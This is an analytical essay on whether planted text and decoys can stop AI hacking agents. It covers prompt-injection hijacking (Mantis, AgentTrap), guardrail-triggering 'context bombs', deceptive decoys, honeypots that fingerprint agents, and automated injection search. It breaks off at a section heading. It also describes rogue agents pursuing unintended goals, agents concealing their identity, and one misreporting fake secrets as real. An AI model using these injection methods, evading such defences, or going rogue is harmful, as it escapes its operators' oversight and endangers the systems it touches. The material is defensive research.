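# Why defending against a rogue AI agent may favour well-resourced defenders with segregated networks and in-house adversarial-ML skills

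## What the argument says

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, pursues a goal over many steps, choosing each action based on what it reads and the results of earlier actions. Some agents can now break into computer networks. Such an agent depends on what it finds there, such as file listings, database records, configuration notes and error messages, and the network's owner controls most of that material. The owner can therefore plant text or data that makes the agent stop, stray from its goal or malfunction. Researchers have begun to test such traps.

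In *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (March 2026), Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and colleagues including Ee and Rosen argued that countermeasures against rogue AI agents may be worthwhile only for defenders with some structural advantage over the attacker. Their best candidate is the US National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals-intelligence agency. Its networks are heavily segregated, meaning they are divided into parts with few, controlled crossings between them, and its skilled staff could develop attacks on AI systems and store them for later use. The argument takes up four paragraphs of a report more than a hundred pages long, and some of its steps rest on a single sentence.

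### Rogue agents and agents under human direction

Ee and colleagues describe agents stronger than those in use when they wrote. They introduced the term highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA) for an AI system that can run a long, multi-stage hacking campaign against a well-defended network without continuous human direction. To qualify, a system must at least match what about ten experienced hackers could do in several months with up to $1 million, which is roughly what a large ransomware gang can put into one operation. They extended two measured trends in the length of tasks that AI systems can finish and estimated that the first HACCA would appear between 2028 and 2030, but they warned that this method was naive.

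Parts of this scenario are already real. *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents* (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026), IAPS's follow-up from May, describes a September 2025 campaign in which a group used Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, against about thirty organisations. The agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic believes the group worked for the Chinese state. The paper also cites April 2026 tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which found that two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, could complete a simulated 32-step intrusion without human help, though only against small and weakly defended networks.

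A rogue AI agent pursues a course of action that its operators did not authorise and do not control. Ee and colleagues describe three ways in which a HACCA could go rogue. The first is misalignment, where the agent works towards a different goal from the one its operators intended; their example is an agent sent to disrupt a foreign military network that spreads into civilian systems and shuts down hospitals. The second is sabotage, where an outsider manipulates the agent's inputs, messages or memory to turn it against its owner. The third is a failure among several agents, whose combined behaviour can get out of control even if each works as designed, much as automated trading systems did in the "flash crash" of 2010. They think loss of control is unlikely with early HACCAs. To last, a rogue agent would have to pay for its own computing power, keep its aims over time and resist its developer's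 attempts to recover it or shut it down.

Sabotage uses the same tools as the countermeasure, which is a problem because text that diverts an agent from its task might also free it from its operators' control. A defender could in principle turn a directed agent into a rogue one. Ee and colleagues note a related tension in a footnote: the better a state protects its own agents against hijacking, the less effective adversarial inputs will be if one of those agents later escapes. They raise the possibility of "selective robustness", in which an agent resists attack in general but remains vulnerable to a covert trigger that its deployer holds.

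Most of the argument about countermeasures applies equally to rogue agents and to agents that a human attacker directs. Planted text acts on the model, whoever set the goal, and the defender usually meets either kind of agent without warning and without knowing which model drives it. But an attacker who sees a directed agent fail can work out why and change its instructions, filters or model before the next attempt, whereas a rogue agent has to repair itself. A rogue agent's developer also has the model and a reason to help stop it, while a hostile government directing an agent would have no such reason. However, a rogue agent's goals may be harder to guess, which may make it harder to know where to plant text. On balance, the case that ordinary defenders are at a disadvantage looks strongest for directed agents. Ee and colleagues write of deployers who install defences and remedy weaknesses,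 which fits this view.

### The basic terms

The countermeasure comes from adversarial machine learning, which *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes as the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of AI systems. An adversarial input is text or data crafted to make an AI system malfunction, reveal information or leave its task. The taxonomy classes these effects as availability breakdown, privacy compromise and integrity violation, respectively. A defensive payload is an adversarial input that a defender plants for an attacking agent to read. Vassilev and colleagues write for people who protect AI systems, so they treat whoever plants the input as the attacker, whereas here the defender plants it and the AI system is the intruder.

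Prompt injection is the form of attack that matters most. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it does not reliably distinguish between them. Someone who can add text to the material can therefore try to pass it off as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues call the attack indirect when the added text is in a web page, file or database that the model consults, and say it requires "resource control", meaning control over outside material the model takes in. The owner of a network has this control from the start over what an intruding agent reads there.

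A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training forbids. The same glossary describes it as something a user does directly, with "query access", meaning that the user sends the model a prompt, sees the answer and tries again. A network owner has no such access to a stranger's agent. Ee and colleagues use jailbreaking as their evidence of what people can achieve against an unfamiliar model, but jailbreakers usually have more access than a defender would. They are also trying to loosen a model's restraints, while the defender wants to interrupt its work. Their record is therefore at best a rough guide to how hard the defender's job would be.

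A model's weights are the numbers it acquired in training, and they determine how it responds to any input. In a white-box attack, the person writing the input has the weights and can calculate which changes to the text push the model towards the desired response. In a black-box attack, that person can only observe responses and must work largely by trial and error. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so any defender who identifies the open-weight model behind an agent can study that model with white-box methods.

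A chokepoint is a place in a network that an intruder must pass through or read from to reach its goal. Ee and colleagues give databases and APIs (the interfaces through which programs request data or services from each other) as examples. They note that the internet as a whole has no central chokepoints from which defenders could disrupt an agent everywhere at once. Defenders therefore have to find or build chokepoints inside their own networks.

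### Where the idea sits among other defences

Ee and colleagues do not expect any single measure to stop a HACCA. They arrange the possible measures in four layers, each giving defenders another chance if the others fail.

| Layer | Aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Slow the spread of HACCA capabilities to malicious actors | Protecting model weights from theft; giving vetted defenders privileged access to strong models |
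| Defend | Leave attackers fewer weak points | Automated discovery and patching of software flaws; automated penetration tests |
| Detect | Notice hostile agents early | Behavioural signatures; shared threat intelligence; honeypots for agents |
| Disrupt | Raise the cost of an operation under way, or end it | Cutting off computing power and money; isolating networks; adversarial inputs |

Adversarial inputs are the last measure in the last layer. The measures before them depend less on the inner workings of the attacker's model. For instance, a HACCA needs computing power, so a cloud provider can hurt it by closing its account, whatever model it uses. Even with the whole layer, the authors think defenders will often manage only to slow an operation or make it more expensive. They think defenders have the best chance of ending an operation before the agent has spread across several providers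 and countries.

Adversarial inputs can also help defenders detect AI agents. Ee and colleagues suggest putting prompt injections into honeypots, which are decoy systems that defenders build to attract and study intruders. A human or an ordinary piece of malware would ignore the hidden instruction, but an AI agent might follow it and reveal itself. Ee and colleagues have doubts about whether this would still work on advanced agents, but they do not reserve it for well-resourced defenders. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend public funding for research on agent honeypots and market incentives for companies to develop them as products. The restrictive claim about structural advantages therefore concerns adversarial inputs used as weapons, and a defender who only wants to detect agents can accept it and still put prompt injections in a honeypot.

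### The argument step by step

Ee and colleagues do not number their premises. Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Adversarial inputs can degrade an AI agent or divert it from its task.
2. An ordinary defender cannot develop a reliable attack on an unknown agent, get the agent to read it, or keep it working once the other side adapts.
3. Chokepoints help to get an attack read. Universal black-box attacks, which work across many situations and need no access to weights, help with the remaining difficulties, especially if the defender holds them secretly in stock.
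4. Agencies such as the NSA have suitable networks and the staff to develop and stockpile such attacks.
5. Defenders without these advantages therefore gain little from adversarial inputs.

Some evidence supports the claim that adversarial inputs can work. Ee and colleagues cite Vassilev and colleagues for the finding that text in an agent's context, which is everything the model can see when it chooses its next action, can hijack the agent and make it take actions someone else chose. They also cite research on prompt injections that copy themselves from one AI application to another through the databases those applications use. HACCAs did not exist when this research was done, so nobody had tried these attacks on one.

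The case for pessimism about ordinary defenders rests on three points. The most reliable attacks on a model benefit from access to its weights, which a defender will not have for an unknown agent. Professional testers can find universal jailbreaks without the weights, but they usually need hundreds or thousands of attempts with feedback from the target. A defender may have only brief contact with an intruder before it adapts or moves on. A footnote makes an exception for open-weight models, because defenders who know which one the agent uses can practise on their own copy for as long as they like.

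Delivering a defensive payload is a separate difficulty. Ee and colleagues compare these payloads to landmines rather than tracking missiles. The defender has to place them in advance, and they do nothing unless the agent encounters them, so the defender needs a good idea of what an unknown agent will look for. Like landmines, they can also work on an intruder nobody has noticed, an advantage that Ee and colleagues don't mention.

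Defenders also face an arms race, because whoever deploys a HACCA has strong reason to protect it from manipulation. The deployer could use software to paraphrase incoming text so that carefully chosen wording loses its effect, or run a classifier to filter out suspicious passages. For commercial reasons, AI companies also keep making their models harder to manipulate, and an attacker who builds on those models benefits without extra work.

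Chokepoints and universal attacks answer different parts of this, and here the original wording is a little loose. Ee and colleagues join the two with an "or", as if either might be enough. But a payload has to be read, has to work on the model that reads it, and has to be one the other side has not yet learned to block. If *r*, *w* and *d* stand for the chances of these three things, each given the ones before it, the chance of success is their product:

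*P* = *r* × *w* × *d*

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an ordinary defender has *r* = 0.1, *w* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.5, so its payload succeeds 1.5 per cent of the time. A chokepoint that raises *r* to 0.9 increases this to 13.5 per cent. Without a chokepoint, a stock of good secret attacks that raises *w* to 0.8 and *d* to 0.9 increases it to about 7 per cent. A defender with both succeeds about 65 per cent of the time. If the real figures are anything like these, the two advantages are worth far more together than apart, which is a better reason for singling out an agency like the NSA than the authors give.

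The same sum shows a gap in the argument. Whether a defence is worthwhile depends on its cost as well as its chance of working, and Ee and colleagues give no figure for either. If an intrusion would cost a company $1 million, a 1.5 per cent chance of stopping it is worth $15,000 per intrusion. Planting a few files may cost much less than that. The conclusion that ordinary defenders gain little follows only if their chances are close to zero or a payload is expensive to make, place and maintain without disturbing their own systems.

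The premise about the NSA has the least support. Ee and colleagues say that the agency's segregated networks "may create natural chokepoints" and that it would have the skilled labour, but they cite nothing for either claim. The conclusion that most defenders gain little doesn't depend on this premise. It follows, if it follows at all, from the difficulties and the ways around them, and it would still hold if the NSA had no useful chokepoints, though in that case perhaps nobody would gain much.

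### How strong a claim this is

Ee and colleagues hedge almost all their claims. They say that adversarial inputs could degrade agents "in principle", but that defenders should treat them as a "speculative moonshot" and not as a main line of defence. They say the measures "may" be worthwhile under certain conditions, and that defenders like the NSA "may" be the best bet. They also describe the measures in all four layers as illustrative, and many of them as still theoretical or untested. IAPS has therefore not shown that the NSA can stop rogue agents with planted text.

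Even with the hedges in place, people could take the argument in three ways, and they call for different evidence.

The argument can be read as a comparative claim that well-resourced agencies gain more from adversarial inputs than other defenders do. The paper clearly supports this reading. It describes the technique as "best suited for advanced defenders", and its discussion of weights, feedback and chokepoints explains why the benefits should be uneven. One could test the claim by comparing how much the same effort achieves in different organisations.

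A stronger, exclusive reading holds that only such agencies gain. The text partly supports this, but its word "only" applies to structural advantages, not to intelligence agencies. The NSA is an example of a defender who has them. A bank that routes every request for customer records through one database also has a chokepoint, and a small firm that learns which open-weight model an intruder uses can prepare against it without being able to query the intruder. A single ordinary defender who stopped capable agents cheaply and repeatedly, with no special advantage, would refute the exclusive reading, but the comparative reading could still be true.

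Nothing in the text supports the last possible reading, that agencies like the NSA should fund these techniques first. Ee and colleagues say only that sophisticated defenders could consider investing in them, and they rank better tracking of the threat above research on any countermeasures. Their short version of the report for policy readers, *When AI Runs the Operations* in Just Security, goes through the four layers without mentioning adversarial inputs and refers to the NSA only as a benchmark for hacking skill. There they argue that policymakers and philanthropists can do most good by supporting tools for under-resourced defenders, whom the market neglects. Two months after the original report, Mittelsteadt and colleagues did prioritise one of the layers, detection, arguing that defenders have to identify an agent before they can sort out the intrusion, adapt their defences or disrupt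 the infrastructure behind it.

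## How planted text can stop or divert an attacking AI agent

Ee and colleagues base their argument on the premise that planted text can degrade an attacking agent or divert it from its task. When they wrote in March 2026, the published tests mostly involved models that developers have since replaced. Several groups have now tried planted text and decoys on much stronger agents. The premise still holds in these tests, but some kinds of text work far better than others.

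### The agent's loop

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes an attacking agent as working in a loop of three steps. First, the model uses the information it has about the target to plan an action, such as scanning a machine for open services. Then the harness, the software around the model, runs the command. Finally, the model reads the output and uses it to plan the next action. The loop ends when the agent reaches its goal or runs out of time, money or permitted steps.

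Planted text enters at the third step. Suppose an agent has broken into a company's cloud account and requests the contents of its password store. The harness copies the reply into the model's context, next to the attacker's instructions and the record of earlier commands. If one entry is a defensive payload, the model reads it along with the real passwords. Unless the harness trims the record, the payload stays in the context in later rounds and can keep influencing the agent.

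A harness can label outside text as data, but the label is only more text. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, studied a harness that wrapped everything from outside servers in markers instructing the model to treat it as data. The agent followed planted instructions anyway, and the two researchers suspect that the markers made the content look more trustworthy. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) compares agents with operating systems, where outside data never determines which program runs next. An agent has no such barrier. Training a model to distrust instructions in the text it reads makes it less likely to follow them, but they still reach the part of the system that makes the decisions.

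### Three effects and what they need

A defender can use planted text to halt an attacking AI agent, mislead it or hijack it. Each of these effects requires different things of the agent.

| Effect | What the planted text does | What the target must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Halting | Sets off the agent's guardrails | It has guardrails, in the model or in the provider's service |
| Misleading | Wastes the agent's effort or gives it a false belief | It explores, and believes enough of what it finds |
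| Hijacking | Gets the agent to carry out the defender's instruction | It obeys text from the target, and has tools or secrets within reach |

Guardrails are the trained refusals and external filters that stop a model from handling forbidden content or tasks. Planted text can halt an attacking agent by triggering them, even if the model doesn't follow instructions in the text and hardly treats it as true. A model with careful safety training may therefore be hard to hijack but easy to halt. Removing the guardrails prevents halting, but false documents can still mislead the model. No single fix protects the attacker's model from being halted, hijacked and misled.

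### Hijacking

Pasquini and colleagues built Mantis, a system that adds decoy services to a machine, such as a file server that accepts anonymous log-ins or a web page with an obvious flaw. When an agent broke into a decoy, Mantis added an instruction to the decoy's reply. Formatting codes hid the instruction from a person looking at a screen but left it in the raw output that a model reads. In one version, obeying the instruction gave the defender control of the attacker's machine. In the other, it led the agent into a tarpit (a trap that holds an intruder in pointless work), in this case a fake file system with endless folders.

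Mantis sent its payload only after the agent had broken in. The break-in confirmed that the visitor was hostile, and the researchers found that agents were easier to steer after making some progress. Instructions presented as the next step of the attack worked better than blunt orders to ignore everything earlier.

The team tested three agents, driven mainly by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on three training machines. Without Mantis, the agents broke in during six to ten of the ten runs of each set-up. With it, they succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, and the defender achieved its chosen sabotage in about 95 per cent of runs. All three machines were very easy targets, which made the test harder for the defence because an agent needed only a few steps to reach the real weakness. Most of Mantis's failures happened when an agent bungled its attack on the decoy and moved on to the real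 service without receiving the payload.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning showed that professional tools had the same weakness. They had an agent built on Cybersecurity AI (CAI), an open-source framework for security testing, inspect a web server they controlled. The page contained a disguised command and a note about a supposed vulnerability. The agent mistook the command for evidence of a flaw, decoded it and prepared to run it. If the researchers had not intercepted it, the server's owner would have gained control of the tester's machine within 20 seconds. All 14 variants of the attack worked until the researchers added four layers of defence to CAI, after which none did. The defences added less than 12 milliseconds of delay and had a false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent.

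The four layers faced only attacks that their designers already knew, so the result is less discouraging than it looks for defenders who hope to hijack agents. A year later, a different approach worked against CAI. In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) placed a decoy page beside a page with a real flaw and used a language model to adapt the decoy's replies to the agent's behaviour. Once the agent was committed, the decoy requested an API key, the credential an agent uses to access its model. CAI handed over its key in five of six runs, although its instructions include checking responses for malicious content.

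The planted text failed against most of the other agents. The researchers ran eight agents, each with two models and three runs per model, and captured a key in 9 of 48 runs. All nine came from CAI and one other agent, PentestAgent. The number of runs in which agents exploited the real flaw fell only from 46 (95.8 per cent) to 38 (79.2 per cent), and those two agents account for six of the eight prevented exploits. Agents driven by Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 recognised the request as an attempt to steal a credential and refused. Another agent, Strix, ran its tools in a sandbox without access to the key, so it could not have revealed the key even if its model had been fooled.

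A capable model or a careful harness therefore resists hijacking better than the other effects of planted text. Hijacking also carries the most legal risk, because a defender who takes over the attacker's machine is hacking back.

### Wasted effort and false beliefs

A decoy can mislead an agent without the agent having to obey any instruction. In *Perry*, Singer, Saquib and colleagues (2025) built a system for testing decoy defences in emulated networks and ran autonomous attackers driven by language models in them. These attackers directed 88 to 92 per cent of their commands at decoy machines. The team also found that closely monitoring machines for contact with decoys could cut data theft by 40 to 100 per cent. Results depended heavily on the attacker, with one layered defence causing delays of between 3 and 49 per cent.

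Simple decoys don't fool stronger agents. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 13 ready-made items from earlier work, including misleading files and prompt injections of the kind Mantis used. They planted all of them around 15 web applications with known flaws and attacked each application with four models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3. With three attempts each and no defence, the attacks succeeded for 29 of the 60 model-application pairs. With all 13 items in place, they still succeeded for 29.

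According to their records, the agents ignored six of the items, including prompt injections, because these were unrelated to what the agents were investigating at the time. They followed up five others but dropped them after one or two checks. In the remaining two cases, the agent had already found better evidence at the real target and kept to it.

AgentSnare, the researchers' own system, invents new decoys as the agent explores. A small language model writes the file or database record that the agent has just looked for, and a separate program records everything invented so that later checks give consistent answers. The models exploited none of the 60 combinations when AgentSnare was running. They spent about half of their actions inside the decoy, and 648 of their 724 claims to have finished the job rested on fake evidence. An agent built to recognise honeypots exploited three of the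 15 applications without a defence and none with AgentSnare. The system needs one graphics card and, unlike a planted file, someone to run it.

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make fixed decoys more effective. Before any attack, a language model reads the application's source code and plans fake pages and credentials to suit it. When a visitor touches one of these, or attacks a spot the plan marked as risky, a router sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. With this defence, successful attacks by Claude Opus 4.8 on 40 real flaws fell from 26 to 5. Successful attacks by ARTEX, a framework that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026, fell from 20 to none, though nine of its 40 defended tasks produced no valid run. On 20 fresh tasks, ARTEX's successes fell from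 15 to none.

ARTEX's attacks often still worked, but on the copy, so the agent had no reason to think it had failed and its reports misled whoever was running it. In 30 of 110 valid runs against the decoys, it reported a planted secret as real, and in five of those the same report dismissed some other item as a decoy. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. Most of the protection came from the router, and the researchers did not compare their design with simply blocking the same visitors, so it's unclear how much the deception added. Planning cost a little over $2 per application.

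False beliefs can also stop an agent without any router. In October 2026 the security company Tracebit tried nine kinds of trap on seven models in a simulated cloud account. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) covers 773 runs, about ten for each combination of model and trap. One trap was a fake security report that labelled the real targets as canaries, decoys that raise an alert when touched. With the report alone, the number of runs that reached any objective fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40 for four of the models (GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek). Some agents believed the report and left exploitable systems untouched.

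This seems to conflict with AgentSnare's finding that fixed items do nothing. A likely explanation is that an agent deciding what to attack already wants to know which targets are traps, and the report covers this, while most of the 13 items raised a new question. Mantis had reported something similar with instructions disguised as the next step of the attack.

Tracebit admits that more capable models have proved harder to deceive. With all nine traps in place, the four models just mentioned reached no objectives, but OpenAI's Astra still reached an objective in eight of ten runs, Claude Opus in three and GLM in two. Astra's average working time rose from 9 minutes to 81, and its average bill from $5.55 to $21.77. Other traps only delayed the attack. One that drew GLM into cracking layers of encryption delayed its first objective from 4 minutes to 31, but GLM still reached an objective in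 all ten runs. Tracebit also acknowledges that some attackers have plenty of time and money.

### Halting the agent

Planted text can halt an agent without being relevant or believable, as long as the agent reads it and a guardrail reacts. The main evidence is Tracebit's July 2026 study, *Context Bombs*. The company uses "context bomb" to mean a short piece of text designed to set off an attacking agent's guardrails.

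Tracebit set up an Amazon cloud account with about 300 resources and made it look like a company's production environment. It deliberately misconfigured the account to open ten attack paths, which ranged from collecting stored passwords to rewriting permissions to become administrator. Tracebit gave each agent a low-privileged user's access keys and told it to act as a red teamer, an authorised tester who plays the attacker. The agent was to explore everything, do as much as possible without destroying anything, and avoid attracting attention where it could.

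The company compared a clean account with an identical one that also held a decoy password, whose value was the planted text. The agents had no warning about the decoy. Over 152 runs with five models, the share of runs in which agents gained full administrator access fell from 57 per cent in the clean account to 5 per cent in the one with the decoy. Complete compromise, meaning administrator access plus a lasting foothold, fell from 36 to 1 per cent of runs, and the share that completed any attack path fell from 91 to 15 per cent.

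Tracebit chose the subject of the text to suit each model. Passages on dangerous biological topics stopped the two Western models. Passages in Chinese on politically sensitive subjects worked best on the three Chinese models, which ran on Chinese providers' services. The company largely avoided text about hacking, because an agent that reaches the decoy has already shown that it will hack. Tracebit's headline figures do not use the same measure for every model.

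| Model | Subject of the planted text | Measure | Clean account | With planted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Biology | Administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Biology | Any attack path | 90% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Chinese politics | Administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Chinese politics | Any attack path | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Chinese politics | Any attack path | 80% | 22% |

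Opus and Gemini were the most capable attackers in the account without planted text, but neither gained administrator access once the text was added. The text disrupted serious attacks most because they require a lot of exploring, which nearly always led the agent to the decoy. An agent that happened to look elsewhere first could still complete one or two minor actions.

Finding text that worked took many attempts. Most passages that made a model refuse when sent alone in a short prompt failed in the middle of an attack. By then the model has usually taken in tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments models read), nearly all of them about ordinary cloud administration, so a passage that made up most of the short prompt is now a tiny part of the input. Longer passages might have made up for this, but Tracebit wanted text short enough to fit in a password field or a database column.

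To screen candidate passages cheaply, Tracebit wrote a program that gave an agent routine maintenance jobs in a small simulated account, where it would come across the text as it worked. Tracebit discarded most candidates at this stage and tried only the rest in the full account. Wrapping the passage in standard prompt-injection devices, such as an urgent notice or a false end-of-document marker, often helped.

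Other research partly explains why a stray passage can stop a model. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined models that developers had trained to reject malicious prompts. These models often reacted to wording that looked like an attack, whatever its purpose. They also rejected harmless tasks more often when the task came late in the prompt, with rejections rising from under 10 per cent to as much as 90 per cent. An agent's latest discovery also comes at the end of its context, but the parallel is only suggestive because Li and colleagues did not test the commercial guardrails that Tracebit set off.

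The effect is too large to be chance, but the figures for single models are rough. If Tracebit divided its runs evenly, each model had about 15 in each condition, and a model with no successes in 15 runs could still have a true success rate of around 20 per cent. The clean account also contained no decoys, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the decoy holding it. The October study largely settles this point, because its baseline account included ordinary canaries and agents still reached an objective in 70 of 71 runs.

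More seriously, the test favoured the defender. In the notation of the previous section, the fall from 57 to 5 per cent means that *r* × *w*, the chance that the agent reads the text and the text works, was about 0.9. But Tracebit knew which models it faced and could try text on them as often as it liked, and no attacker adapted, so *d* was in effect 1. Tracebit did not test models stripped of their guardrails, and planted text might have no effect on them. It also did not test OpenAI's models or Claude Fable 5, whose guardrails blocked the experiment.

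Tracebit also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells canaries and now offers the planted text as an option in them, though it has published the text for anyone to use. In the company's announcement, *Context bombs*, Cox (2026) concedes that the technique "won't stop everything".

### Detection when disruption fails

In the July study, no agent completed an attack path without setting off an alert, even in the runs where the planted text failed to stop it. The defender's systems raise the alert when something reads the decoy, regardless of how the model reacts to the text. A canary can therefore catch an agent that has no guardrails or ignores every planted instruction, as long as it reads the decoy.

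An agent can defeat a canary by recognising it and staying away. One experimental agent, Rouxii, identified 97 per cent of open-source honeypots when its prompt listed the telltale signs, and 19 per cent when it did not. An alert is also little use if nobody acts on it in time. In an earlier Tracebit study that Cox describes, the best models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and canaries gave defenders about eight minutes' warning.

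An ordinary decoy alert doesn't show whether the intruder is a person, a simple script or an AI agent. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, used prompt injection to tell them apart. They put vulnerable-looking servers on the public internet and hid instructions for language models in log-in messages, command outputs and files. A person might also follow these instructions, but would need several seconds to read and answer them, while the AI agents that the researchers tested typically replied within 1.7 seconds. In about three months, they recorded 8,130,731 attempts to break in and only eight possible AI agents, at least one of which answered so slowly that it was probably a human. The true number of agents could have been higher, because any that ignored the instructions would not have been counted.

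That method gets weaker as models learn to reject injected instructions, and newer honeypots collect evidence in other ways. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) set up services that give an agent what it is seeking only after it does something that reveals information about it. To obtain credentials, for example, it might first have to write a record explaining the change it is making. Models write such records differently, and the researchers identified the right model out of 15 about 90 per cent of the time. Agents told to hide their identity still gave useful evidence through their writing.

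*Stinging the Swarm* (2026) found a similar pattern in a honeypot that imitates industrial controllers. Agents whose operators had told them to conceal their identity and instructions gave no genuine answers to direct questions about them. When the same questions appeared as a device setting or a diagnostic form, even the most guarded agents revealed something 48 per cent of the time. Their orders covered what they said in conversation, and they did not seem to apply those orders to filling in a form.

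A defender can also use an alert to disrupt an attack in a way that does not depend on the model. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) connected a decoy log-in service to a gateway that cuts off any client that touches the decoy. In a cloud test, the gateway was refusing the attacker's requests within about 0.3 seconds, even though the attacker held a valid key. A legitimate client was unaffected.

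Ghifiardi also measured how much decoys add to ordinary security work, which the other studies did not. The target was a database service with a page that leaked its real access key. A small open-weight model stole the records in 20 of 20 runs. When Ghifiardi closed the leak, the model failed in all 20. When Ghifiardi instead replaced the leaked key with a decoy key, or canary, the model again failed in all 20, and the gateway identified it and cut it off in 19 of them. The canary therefore helped detect the attacker but prevented no more thefts than closing the leak did. The comparison used one known weakness and a model far below the frontier, so it provides little evidence about how much decoys add when the defender hasn't found the flaw and so can't close it.

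In an earlier trial, the decoys were beside the leak, but the agent never looked at them because it already had a working key. Ghifiardi concludes that a trap has to lie on the attacker's path.

Canaries also depend on legitimate users leaving them alone, which AI agents don't always do. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key found the canary, chose it instead and lost its access. Planted text that halts or misleads an intruder could do the same to a company's own agents. Tracebit suggests choosing text that affects only models the company doesn't use, and argues that an agent on a routine job is less likely than an intruder to read every password in the store.

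## Why attacks are hard to prepare against an unknown agent

Most of the successes described above came from people who knew which models they would face and could test their text beforehand. Ee and colleagues doubt that an ordinary defender, who may meet an unknown agent only briefly, will be able to do the same. In the formula *P* = *r* × *w* × *d*, this lack of preparation lowers *w*, the chance that a payload works on the agent that reads it.

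### How people find working attacks

People find text that diverts a model by searching for it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) describes the search as a four-step loop in which the searcher proposes candidate texts, scores each by its effect on the model, selects the best, and uses them to improve the next batch. A person at a keyboard does this informally, and a program can do it thousands of times an hour.

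How much a searcher learns from a failed attempt depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, they can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would shift the model's output, so even a text that fails completely helps them find a better one. A black-box searcher has no gradients, but some services return the probabilities the model gave to each possible next word, which helps to distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. If the service returns only the finished reply, most failures look the same to the searcher.

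Gradients are of limited help to an attacker because text consists of separate words, which can't be adjusted by tiny amounts. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks unreliable. One well-known method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize a string of 20 tokens. The researchers generally recommend methods that work directly on the wording, none of which needs the weights. The main benefit of having the weights may therefore be that an attacker can run the model on their own machines and make hundreds of thousands of attempts without anyone noticing or closing the account.

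Black-box searches also take many attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with government institutes and AI developers. The 464 participants tried to hijack agents by hiding instructions in the emails, code and web pages that the agents read. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, about once in 31 attempts. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, they succeeded about once in 200. Participants could read the whole conversation up to where their text was inserted, knew exactly which action they wanted from the agent, and saw its response before trying again.

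A network owner has much less information. It sees an unknown agent's requests to its machines, but not the agent's instructions or reasoning, and it may get only a few tries before the agent leaves. At the competition's success rate for Opus 4.5, the chance that at least one of ten independent tries would work is about 5 per cent. This figure may be too low for a defender, because the competitors included beginners and usually had to make the agent do something harmful and then hide it from its user, whereas a defender may only need the agent to stop. Even so, untested text will probably fail against a resistant model, as Ee and colleagues suggest.

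Automated searches also have trouble with resistant models, because they need an occasional success to learn from. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model to write prompt injections, rewarding it whenever one worked. With two established training methods, every attempt against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra failed, so the attacking model learned nothing.

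The researchers solved this by training in stages. They started with an older target, GPT-5-nano, moved on to Luna once the attacking model could sometimes beat it, and then to Terra. The finished attacker hijacked Luna within ten tries in 93.8 per cent of test cases and Terra in 45 per cent. When training began with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the success rate against Luna within ten tries was 1.4 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent when it began with GPT-5-nano. A defender could train this way before an attack but would struggle to do so during one.

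### Practising on a copy

Ee and colleagues make an exception for open-weight models, because a defender that knows which model the agent uses can practise on its own copy, ideally in a replica of its network. Honeypots like those described above may reveal the model. If attackers mostly use a handful of popular models, the defender can instead prepare text for each and plant all of it before any intruder arrives.

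The exception is probably wider than Ee and colleagues allow, because anyone with an account can also query commercial models. Tracebit prepared its context bombs for Claude and Gemini this way. Providers can restrict this access, and guardrails blocked Tracebit's experiment on Claude Fable 5, but a defender can usually make far more attempts this way than it could during an intrusion. The agents that outsiders cannot practise on are those with a private model, such as one a government has trained for itself, or a heavily modified public model. These agents may also be the most dangerous. Ee and colleagues expect sophisticated operators to host their own models, which rules out most commercial models but leaves open-weight ones.

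A defender who knows which model an agent uses must still account for its harness, which has its own instructions, filters and rules for trimming text. One test suggests that practising on a good imitation of the agent is enough. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models, using as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of that kind. OpenAI set it against an AI agent that managed a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red had a description of the system and practised on a simulated agent. Its attacks then achieved all three of their goals on the real one: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order.

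GPT-Red did not fully know the real agent's model or harness, so its position was a little like a defender's. But the simulation closely matched the real agent, whereas a defender would have to guess at an unknown agent's harness.

### Transfer and universal attacks

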